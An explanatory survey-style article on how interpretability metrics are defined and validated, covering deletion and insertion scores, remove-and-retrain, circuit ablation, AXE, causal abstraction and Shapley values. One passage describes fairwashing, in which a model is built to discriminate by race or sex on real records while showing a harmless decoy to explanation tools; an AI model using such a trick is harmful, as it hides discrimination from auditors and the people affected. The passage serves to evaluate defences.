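# Interpretability metrics and whether they can be validated without human studies

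## What interpretability metrics try to measure

Interpretability research studies what machine-learning models compute and why they produce their outputs. The resulting explanations are readable accounts of what a model, or part of one, does. An interpretability metric assigns a number to an explanation, or to part of a model, meant to measure how good or how understandable it is. Researchers use these numbers to compare explanation methods and to decide how much to trust an explanation of a system that nobody can read directly.

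Most current work concerns neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and each entry in the list is a neuron. Anyone who has the weights can compute every activation exactly, but looking at millions of these numbers reveals almost nothing about why the network produced a particular output, such as a loan refusal or the end of a sentence.

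Early researchers inspected neurons one at a time and found that many respond to several unrelated concepts, so later researchers turned to directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Researchers call a neuron or direction a *feature* when they treat it as one unit to explain. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a feature's activation must both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect the behaviour that goes with it.

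Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates an activation vector *h* as *Dz*. The columns of *D* form a large dictionary of directions, and *z* is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The standard training objective penalises the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients. Neither term measures whether a person can understand the resulting features.

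A *circuit* is a set of model components that together carry out a task. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences, for example by predicting C after A B C A B. One component copies information about each symbol to the position after it, and a second component uses that information to find the C that followed the earlier B. An explanation of a circuit is usually a labelled diagram. For a feature, it may be a sentence or a set of example inputs, and for a decision, it is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels or words that mattered.

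### Four properties of an explanation

Suppose a bank trains a small network on three facts about each applicant: income, debt and years in the current job. The network ends up with a few thousand weights whose combined effect is to approve a loan when income is more than twice the debt, and to ignore the job. Three people offer explanations:

- (a) the full list of weights
- (b) "it looks at income and debt"
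- (c) "it looks at employment"

Explanation (a) leaves nothing out, so it is as *faithful* as an explanation can be, meaning that it matches what the model really computes. But it is almost unreadable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) calls transparency at the level of a whole model *simulatability*, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) says this requires that a human can reasonably inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output. Nobody could do that with a few thousand weights without a computer.

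Explanation (b) is true but incomplete, since it gives neither the direction of the comparison nor the factor of two. Its strength is *understandability*, which is how well someone given the explanation can predict or describe what the model does. Most readers will guess that income helps and debt hurts. Explanation (c) is false, but it has *plausibility*, the power to convince people, because borrowers expect lenders to care about jobs.

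Readers of (b) and (c) would expect different decisions for two applicants. The first has an income of 40,000, a debt of 30,000 and twenty years in the same job, and the model refuses her. A reader of (c) would expect approval, while a reader of (b) could not be sure. The second has no job, 90,000 a year in rents and a debt of 10,000. The model approves him, which a reader of (b) would expect but a reader of (c) would not. Among ordinary applicants, however, people with steady jobs tend to earn more, so a reader of (c) would still predict better than chance. A false explanation can therefore score fairly well on prediction if the tester picks ordinary cases.

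*Usefulness* is the improvement an explanation brings on a real task. If a data-entry fault has doubled some applicants' debts, an auditor who trusts (b) will check the debt column and one who trusts (c) will waste a week on employment records. An engineer with (a) and a computer may beat both by rerunning the network on altered debts. The ranking of the three explanations therefore depends on who does the work and with what tools. Barez and colleagues write understandability and usefulness as differences between two groups of people:

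explanation utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

debugging utility = P(error fixed | explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

An explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better at their task because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can assess an explanation's plausibility but not its faithfulness, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a court judge relies on it to understand a prediction of reoffending.

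In their survey, Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation scheme whose five dimensions cover both properties of the model and properties of the reader. Four of them (attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability and causal validity) require only experiments on the model. The fifth, human interpretability, requires user studies or expert evaluation, and the survey lists the cost and subjectivity of those studies among the scheme's limitations. Barez and colleagues also complain that researchers often demonstrate how understandable a method's outputs are but give less attention to their faithfulness, which rewards persuasive explanations.

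### Why a metric is hard to check

A bank can grade a model that predicts loan defaults by waiting to see who repays and counting the errors. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) describes why explanations are harder to grade. A model turns an input *x* into a prediction *ŷ*, which can be compared with the true label *y* in the test data. An explanation method turns the model and its prediction into an explanation *ê*, but the data contain no true explanation *e* to compare it with. A metric then turns *ê* into a quality score *q̂*. Because *e* is unknown, the true quality *q* is unknown too, so the uncertainty about the explanation carries over to the metric.

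Metrics with the same stated purpose can conflict. In a demonstration by Hedström and colleagues on a digit classifier, one explanation method ranked first or third depending on the faithfulness metric used. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two faithfulness metrics for written explanations on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, reached opposite verdicts in 48% of cases on average across four language models. Two fair coins would disagree 50% of the time. The conflict does not show that either metric is wrong. Each proxy for faithfulness rests on its own assumptions and may capture a different aspect of it, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out.

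A known correct explanation would settle such conflicts, but it is not obvious what that explanation should be. One can correctly state the loan rule as either "income is more than twice the debt" or "debt is less than half of income". In larger networks the alternatives differ in more than wording, because a researcher can describe one circuit at several levels of abstraction. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, observe that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. Even a universally accepted metric would need a threshold for good quality, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, found that few offer a clear one.

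### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, objected that much evaluation of interpretability relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, ordered by how closely each resembles the final use.

*Application-grounded evaluation* tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. Auditors at the bank would look for wrongful refusals with and without the explanation. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* gives the example of radiologists testing software that marks fractures in X-rays. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline: how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. This level gives the strongest evidence because it tests the objective directly, but it also costs the most.

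*Human-grounded evaluation* uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what change to the input would alter the decision. For the refused applicant with an income of 40,000, that change is reducing her debt to below 20,000, which nobody could work out from (b) alone. Choosing between explanations mostly measures plausibility, and participants might well choose (c), whereas both kinds of simulation give evidence about understandability.

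*Functionally-grounded evaluation* involves no people and instead uses a formal quantity as a proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once human experiments have validated the class of models or the quantity. They also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. A paper that reports sparser models as more interpretable therefore depends on a separate experiment showing that sparsity helped readers. Without one, the paper has shown only that its models are sparser.

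"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) leaves open which proxy suits which task, but outlines a way to find out. Researchers would build a table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and task performance in the cells, then use statistical methods to extract the hidden factors that make some methods work for some tasks. Candidate factors include the user's available time, the user's expertise and the number of separate ideas in an explanation. Cheaper laboratory experiments could then test each factor. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that the table would be expensive, since every cell requires a study in a real application. Evaluation without people would therefore first require many human studies, which few papers run.

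### Reliability and validity

A metric is *reliable* if repeating the measurement under irrelevant changes gives the same result, and *valid* if it measures what its users say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, take both ideas from the social sciences and illustrate unreliability with a scoring system for teachers. An experienced New York teacher received 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a swing too large to reflect a change in his teaching.

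A metric that prefers shorter explanations is reliable, since it will rank "it looks at employment" above "it looks at income and debt" on every repetition, but it is worthless as a measure of faithfulness. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) state in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

Researchers can test reliability without an answer key, and this makes it the natural place to start. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, did so for automated interpretability scores, in which one language model describes a feature and another tests the description. They used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

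ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

A reliability estimate near 1 means that features keep their scores across repetitions, and a value below 0.5 counts as poor. For a score that measures how well a second model predicts the feature's activity, the estimate was −0.02 on the small language model Pythia-160M when only the random draw of example texts changed. A researcher who picked the best features by that score would have picked different ones after a new draw. Changing the source of the texts also changed the scores, but van der Ben and colleagues interpret this result more cautiously, because a feature may really behave differently on encyclopedia articles than on computer code. A reliability test therefore depends on correctly judging which changes should not affect the score.

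Hedström and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine a metric's validity without ground truth. That is right if validity means a final verdict, but Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree, so partial evidence can count. This evidence concerns whether a score covers the whole concept, correlates with things it should predict, and does not vary with unrelated things. Suppose someone scrambled the loan network's weights and explanation (b) still received the same high faithfulness score. That would show that the metric had failed, even if nobody knew the true explanation of the scrambled network.

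Agreement with other metrics is weaker evidence than it looks. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparison with poorly validated measures gives a false sense of security. For example, two scores for the risk of reoffending may agree because both count arrests, so both miss crimes that led to no arrest. A metric that is valid for one purpose may also not be valid for another. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains in its summary of measurement theory that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. A good result with lay people who predict loan decisions would support the claim that applicants can anticipate the bank's decisions, but it would not show whether auditors can find faults in them.

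### What "solving" a metric could mean

One possible solution is to define a good explanation by conditions that every good explanation must meet, then prove that a method or score satisfies them. It is difficult to find conditions strong enough to exclude bad explanations. Tomsett and colleagues note that a saliency map with the same relevance for every pixel satisfies several axioms from the literature, including continuity and the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. In the loan case, the equivalent would be equal shares for income, debt and employment.

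A definition also needs a tolerance for error. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will depart from the model on some inputs. They therefore call for degrees of faithfulness, perhaps separate ones for different tasks or regions of the input space. The acceptable error depends on what the explanation is for. Understandability is a further problem for any purely formal definition, because the same sentence may be clear to a banker but not to a loan applicant.

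A more empirical solution is to validate a proxy with people once and then reuse it without them. Tree depth could be such a proxy if experiments showed that people predict the outputs of shallow decision trees better than those of deep ones. This would greatly reduce the need for human studies, but researchers may be tempted to apply the result too broadly. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect researchers to optimise for a formal proxy once they have one, and doing so may produce explanations unlike any the original participants saw. Researchers would then need to validate the proxy again on those explanations.

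The remaining candidate is a test with known answers. Researchers build a model whose workings they know, apply an explanation method and check whether the metric gives the right explanation a good score. Planting a rule in the training data is not enough. Even if the bank's past decisions had all followed the income rule, the network might have learned some other pattern that gives the same results. Hedström and colleagues therefore argue that true explanation labels require perfect knowledge of the model. Such knowledge is possible with simple models, but the findings may not carry over to complex ones. When Tomsett and colleagues tried to generate true saliency maps from images built by explicit rules, they had to use very simple models, and the results did not match those from more complex models.

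## Scoring an explanation by changing the model or its input

A researcher who has no correct explanation to compare against can still test what an explanation implies about the model. If an explanation highlights an applicant's debt, it implies that a different debt could have changed the decision, and anyone with access to the model can change the debt and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes. Such tests are the obvious candidates for measuring faithfulness without human participants.

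### Deleting inputs and keeping inputs

Many of these metrics start from a ranking of the inputs by importance, which a saliency map supplies for the pixels of an image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two of them. For the *deletion* metric, the researcher removes pixels step by step, the most important first, and records the probability that the model still gives to its original answer. Write f(x) for that probability on the full image and x₍ₖ₎ for the image after k of L steps:

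deletion = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ f(x₍ₖ₎), summed from k = 0 to L

The result approximates the area under the probability curve. A low value is good because it means the probability fell as soon as the top-ranked pixels were removed. For the *insertion* metric, the researcher instead starts from a blank image and adds pixels in order of importance, so a good map makes the probability rise early and gives a large area.

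For text, researchers often use a simpler pair of scores associated with DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets. If R is the set of highlighted words, then:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, since removing the highlighted words hurts the prediction. Its sufficiency score should be low, despite the name, since the highlighted words alone should preserve the prediction.

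The two scores can conflict even when we know exactly how the model works. For example, the model f = x1 OR x2 outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The table compares it with x1 AND x2, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Both inputs start at 1, and deleting an input means setting it to 0.

| Model | Highlighted inputs | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
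| x1 OR x2 | x1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 OR x2 | x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 AND x2 | x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 AND x2 | x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 |

For the OR model, highlighting x1 gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score and a perfect sufficiency score. Both scores are correct, because x1 was sufficient to produce the output but not necessary. The two scores often conflict in practice too. For example, a film review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful" may stay positive if either word is removed.

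An explanation that highlights both inputs gets a perfect score on both metrics, whether the model computes OR or AND. Yet those two models give different outputs on half of all possible input combinations. Perfect scores therefore show that the explanation lists the right inputs, but they don't show how the model combines them.

### Inputs unlike any seen in training

A researcher who deletes an input has to put something in its place. The network in the loan example approves a loan when income is more than twice the debt, so it refuses the applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 30,000. If the researcher "deletes" her debt by setting it to zero, the network approves her and debt looks decisive. If the researcher instead uses the average debt, say 25,000, the network still refuses her and debt looks irrelevant.

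A photograph with hundreds of black squares resembles nothing in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall even if the deleted pixels didn't matter. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) therefore prefers deletion, which starts from the real image, to insertion, which starts from a blank one far from any real input. It also points out that deletion rewards sharply focused maps and insertion rewards spread-out ones. So the choice of metric can decide which explanation method scores best.

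Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the damaged images and measures how far its accuracy falls. The new model is trained and tested on images damaged in the same way, so a fall in accuracy means the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones could not replace.

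ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for every combination of explanation method and amount removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used only three, but its eight methods and five removal levels still required 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, so the experiment used the much smaller images of CIFAR-10.

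Retraining also means that the score describes a new model, not the original one. Suppose the original network uses only income, but the bank's data also include the tax each applicant paid, which is a fixed share of income. After the researcher deletes the income column, a new network can learn the same rule from tax, and accuracy does not fall. ROAR would then give income a low importance score, although the original network depended on it completely. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when inputs are fully redundant, the score may not fall until all of them are removed, which is the OR problem again.

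*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that the retrained model can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. For example, if a saliency map is used to delete a bird from an image, the hole still has the shape of a bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and a later variant, ROAD, consistently give blurry maps higher scores. This fits an experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised its ROAR results to match those of the best competitors. Smoothing a map adds no information about the model, so the improvement must have come from the shape of the deleted regions.

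### How far the metrics agree

If deletion, insertion and their relatives all measured faithfulness well, they should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, tested this with five metrics and six explanation methods on nine image models and five language models. Three of the metrics only require changes to the input. MoRF, "most relevant first", is a deletion score turned round so that higher is better:

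MoRF = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ (f(x) − f(x₍ₖ₎))

ABPC, the "area between the perturbation curves", compares deletion in order of importance with deletion in the reverse order:

ABPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ (f(x with the k least important parts removed) − f(x with the k most important parts removed))

For infidelity, the researcher subtracts many random perturbations I from the input and checks whether the importance values A predict the resulting changes in output:

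infidelity = average of (I · A − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

Of the other two metrics, one compares explanations with a consensus across several models, and the other compares them with patches planted in the images. The results below are for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and cover a random map and three widely used saliency methods.

| Saliency map | MoRF (high is good) | ABPC (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
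|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 |
| GradCAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 |

A different method scores best on each metric. GradCAM ranks first of the three real methods on ABPC but last on the other two. The random map's MoRF score is nearly as high as GradCAM's, presumably because removing scattered pixels ruins the picture whichever pixels they are. ABPC largely cancels this effect because a random order does the same damage forwards and backwards, so the random map scores close to zero. A deletion score therefore means little without a random map's score to compare it with.

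Across all pairs of models and methods, the correlation between MoRF and ABPC was only 0.29, although both are built from deletion curves. Between MoRF and infidelity it was −0.06. ABPC and infidelity agreed better, with a correlation of −0.44 (the sign is negative because low infidelity is good). These figures mix differences between models with differences between explanation methods, so they do not show exactly how often two metrics would pick different methods for the same model. They do show that the metrics are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues do not expect any one kind of metric to measure faithfulness accurately, and they recommend using several together "until more principled metrics emerge".

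### Removing parts of a circuit

The same experiments work inside the network. An explanation that names a circuit implies that the circuit can do the task without the rest of the model, so a researcher can *ablate* everything else, which means replacing its activations with values that carry no information about the input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a clear version of the usual score. Let m be a measure of performance on the task, M the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the model with everything ablated:

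faithfulness(C) = average of (m(C) − m(∅)) / average of (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness is the same fraction, but the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. A perfect circuit then scores 0, because nothing outside it can do the task.

The OR problem also applies to circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the connections in a circuit into AND, OR and additive groups. It proves that the smallest fully faithful circuit includes every AND connection but only one from each OR group, while the smallest complete circuit includes every OR connection but only one from each AND group. A search for small, faithful circuits will therefore tend to discard backup routes. Measurements in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) show this in a trained language model. For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at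 most 50 neurons recovered at least 95% of the model's prediction, and the median circuit needed only 12. But for some prompts, removing a small circuit that reproduced the prediction left much of the predicted word's probability intact, because other neurons also supported that word.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain how to detect both patterns. Corrupting one component at a time in a normal run reveals both inputs of an AND but neither input of an OR. Restoring one component at a time in a corrupted run does the reverse. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends running both tests, because papers often describe a set of components as *the* mechanism after showing only that changing those components is enough to change the output.

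Even the plain faithfulness score depends heavily on how the researcher ablates. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identified six choices, including the size of the components, the replacement value and the text positions where the replacement is made. The seven earlier studies it reviewed each used a different combination. Its main case was a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original study of the circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. With other reasonable choices, Miller and colleagues obtained scores above 100% and below zero.

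The score even depended on whether preferences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 points on one prompt and by 0.5 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and by 1. Dividing the average preferences gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. The second calculation also gave much higher scores on the real circuit. Its percentages varied widely between prompts, so the circuit behaved differently from the model on many of them despite a good average.

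Miller and colleagues then turned to tiny transformers whose workings are known because they are compiled from written programs. One model reports what share of the preceding letters are x's. One of its connections supplies only the position of each letter, which is the same for every text. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another text therefore changes nothing, which suggests that the connection is not part of the circuit. But replacing it with zeros removes the position information and makes the model fail, so by that test the connection belongs. Three search algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the algorithms. Which circuit is correct depends on whether researchers count working out positions as part of the task.

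Ablation can still be useful despite this dependence. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so a high score after mean ablation, which replaces activations with their averages, is unlikely to overstate a circuit's quality. Scores above 100% are a reason not to rely on that argument, since ablation must have improved performance in those cases. The removed neurons may have been suppressing the answer, a possibility that *Sparse Transformer* mentions. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes the dependence visible by reporting results for several kinds of ablation, and it returns no score when the denominator is close to zero.

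Some findings hold when the method changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup attention heads, which take over when other components fail, in the same GPT-2 circuit. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave accuracies between 0.60 and 0.75 under four kinds of replacement, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking them by the effect of joint removal gave accuracies between 0.94 and 0.97 under all four.

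In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a higher faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's, and checked it against how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. Among circuits found by four search algorithms on four language tasks, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often in 13% to 24% of pairs. The replacement value mattered here too. Among circuits they built by altering a known circuit for comparing years, such reversals occurred in 4% of pairs when the replacement values were activations from other prompts, and in 53% when they were zeros.

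They conclude that ablation distorts the conditions in which a circuit operates, and they support this by showing that restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected reversals. But their second test also runs the circuit with replaced activations, taken from other prompts. The jump to 53% therefore reflects a comparison between setting activations to zero and another kind of ablation, which may also misrepresent what the intact model does. The result is good evidence that a high score does not establish which circuit is better, but weaker evidence about which one the model uses.

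### AXE: scoring without deletion

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid artificial inputs altogether. Their metric, AXE, applies to explanations that rank the columns of a table by importance, and it rests on the idea that important columns should help someone predict the model's decisions. It works as follows:

1. Take one record and the *n* columns that its explanation ranks highest.
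2. Ignore all other columns and find the *k* records in the dataset with the most similar values.
3. Predict the model's decision on the original record from its decisions on those neighbours.
4. Repeat for every record, each with its own explanation, and report the share of correct predictions.

If an explanation identifies income as the deciding factor in one applicant's case, AXE checks whether applicants with similar incomes received the same decision. It does not run the model on invented applicants.

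Rawal and colleagues compare AXE with PGI, which measures how much the output changes after small random changes to the inputs an explanation ranks as most important. In their simplest example, a model outputs 1 whenever X1 is positive and ignores X2, and both inputs equal 2 in the record to explain. Small changes to either input leave the output at 1, so PGI gives zero to both the right explanation, which names X1, and the wrong one, which names X2. Larger changes give the two explanations different scores but create points unlike the data. AXE gives the right explanation about 1.0 and the wrong one about 0.5.

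The main experiment concerns *fairwashing*, which means hiding a model's discrimination by manipulating its explanations. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, query the model on artificial records near the real one. An attacker can therefore build a model that bases its decisions on race or sex for real records but on a harmless decoy column for artificial ones. Rawal and colleagues tested ten combinations of dataset and attack, using data on credit and criminal justice. AXE scored the explanation that named race or sex above the one that named the decoy in all ten. PGI did so in seven, and PGU, which changes the *unimportant* inputs, in only three. The attack works against PGI and PGU, as it does against LIME and SHAP, because all four rely on the model's behaviour on artificial records.

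AXE has a different weakness, because a column can predict a model's decisions without influencing them. The bank's network in the earlier example uses income but not tax, which is a fixed share of income. Applicants with similar incomes also pay similar tax, so an explanation that names tax gets the same AXE score as one that names income. Changing the tax figure alone would expose the error, but no real applicant has the resulting combination of values, and Rawal and colleagues exclude such tests on principle. On the OR model, with all four input combinations equally common, AXE gives x1 alone a perfect score because every record with x1 = 1 has the output 1. In this respect AXE behaves like the sufficiency score, except that it uses real records instead of blanking out inputs.

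*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, January 2026) is a follow-up that applies these ideas to *Rashomon sets*, groups of models that make similar predictions but can work differently. Under its criteria, a metric must favour different explanations when two such models use different mechanisms, and the same explanation when they differ only on unrealistic inputs. Metrics that compare an explanation with a fixed reference can fail the first requirement. For instance, if one linear model gives its two inputs weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.5 and 0.3, metrics that use only signs and rank order cannot distinguish the models.

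The follow-up reports the same fairwashing results as the 2025 paper, so it mainly contributes the argument. AXE meets the first requirement only in part, because it uses only the records, the model's predictions and the explanation. If two networks make the same prediction for every record in the dataset, any explanation will get the same AXE score for both, even if one network uses income and the other uses tax. An auditor who needs to tell them apart must either test unrealistic applicants or look inside the networks.

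### Should people judge faithfulness?

All of these metrics leave human opinion out of the score, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they should. They write that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct explanations to train or test against. They also reject human labels of the right answer, because such labels reflect what the model *should* do, while a faithful explanation must account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. *RISE* makes a similar case for deletion and insertion, arguing that a metric that depends on people cannot show what caused the model's decision.

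The argument is convincing when participants only look at explanations and rate them. Someone who sees a heat map over a goldfish can say whether it looks sensible, but can't see what the network did with those pixels. The argument is less convincing as a general rule, because a person can check an explanation of x1 OR x2 against the truth table, and an engineer who understands one component of a large network can reject a false claim about that component even if they still need help with the rest.

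People can also take part in a test without giving an opinion. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output, as a way to measure how closely an explanation reproduces a model's decisions. The score depends on the model's output rather than the participants' approval, though a false explanation can still do well on ordinary cases.

Automatic metrics also require human judgement. Researchers must choose what replaces a deleted pixel, and whether a circuit for completing names should include the part of the model that predicts that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include that part and mean ablation if it should not. That decision depends on what the researcher wants to know, and it cannot be made by measuring the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule therefore holds for ratings of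 explanations, but following it does not remove human choices from the remaining scores.

### What a perfect score leaves out

The formulas above give a perfect score to the full list of a network's weights, which is faithful but almost unreadable. If the "circuit" is the entire model, then m(C) equals m(M), so faithfulness is exactly 1. Ablating that circuit leaves nothing, so completeness is exactly 0. A saliency map that highlights every pixel does equally well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

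Researchers usually respond by also asking for small circuits or short lists of inputs. This excludes the full network, but size is only a proxy for how understandable an explanation is. The published GPT-2 circuit for completing names has 963 connections in the version Geng and colleagues used, a small part of the model but far more than a reader can follow unaided. A circuit of 12 neurons may be no clearer if nobody knows what activates the neurons.

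The labels on a circuit's components make it readable, but they don't affect its ablation scores. In the circuit that continues repeated sequences, one component copies information about each symbol to the next position. If a researcher relabelled that component "detects French", the circuit's faithfulness and completeness would stay the same, because both depend only on which components the researcher removes.

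## Formal definitions of a correct explanation and their limits

A formal definition of a correct explanation would have to cover the explanation's claims about what each component does, which ablation scores do not measure. Researchers could derive a metric from such a definition instead of comparing candidate metrics by experiment. The field has not agreed on a definition, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) refers readers to a theory called causal abstraction.

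### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat an explanation as a simple algorithm and ask whether the network behaves like it under experiment. An *alignment* connects the two. It gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons and a rule for translating their activations into a value of that variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the network, running it and translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm:

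translate(run(network with change i)) = run(algorithm with translated change i)

The usual change is an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations of one group of neurons, then runs it on a base input while overwriting that group with the recorded values. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the algorithm. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of these experiments in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

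Here is a simplified version of an example from Geiger and colleagues. A network receives four inputs, each 0 or 1. It should answer yes if the pairs (x1, x2) and (x3, x4) are both equal or both unequal. Its hidden neurons compute

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

and it answers yes when h1 + h2 = h3 + h4. One explanation is that h1 and h2 together store whether the first pair is equal. Take the base input 1, 1, 0, 1, whose first pair is equal and second pair unequal, so the answer is no. The source input 1, 0, 0, 0 has an unequal first pair. If the algorithm receives "unequal" from the source, both pairs now count as unequal and it answers yes. In the network, the swap changes (h1, h2) from (0, 0) to (1, 0), both sums equal 1, and the answer is also yes.

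The table gives the result over all 256 combinations of base and source input for this explanation and two false ones.

| Explanation | Matching outputs | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 store whether the first pair is equal | 256 | 100% |
| h1 alone stores whether the first pair is equal | 168 | 66% |
| h1 and h2 store the value of x1 | 128 | 50% |

All three explanations come with an algorithm that answers every ordinary input correctly, so testing outputs alone could not distinguish them. IIA does distinguish them, and the false claim about x1 scores no better than guessing on it.

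Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and Sun and Toneva object that this makes it hard to reason about partial explanations. Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, but anyone using it must choose a measure of similarity, a probability for each intervention and a way to summarise the results. IIA is one such combination. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and all three explanations in the table score 100%.

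Nor does the definition require simplicity. Every network is a perfect abstraction of itself, so the full list of weights passes this test too.

Trained networks can also be harder to match to an algorithm than this example. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on the same task with richer inputs. Researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of neurons, but they succeeded after rotating the activation space, which replaces individual neurons with weighted combinations of neurons. They found the rotation with *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts it step by step to increase the agreement between the network and the algorithm.

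### Shapley values and the missing baseline

For feature importance, the best-known formal standard comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players who win a prize together should divide it. In the machine-learning version the players are the d inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The share of input k is

φ_k = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S with k) − v(S)), summed over all sets S without k

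This is the average change in output when k becomes known, over every order in which the inputs could become known. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the difference between knowing all inputs and knowing none.
- **Symmetry:** inputs that always contribute equally receive equal shares.
- **Dummy:** an input that never changes the output receives zero.
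- **Linearity:** the shares for the sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each.

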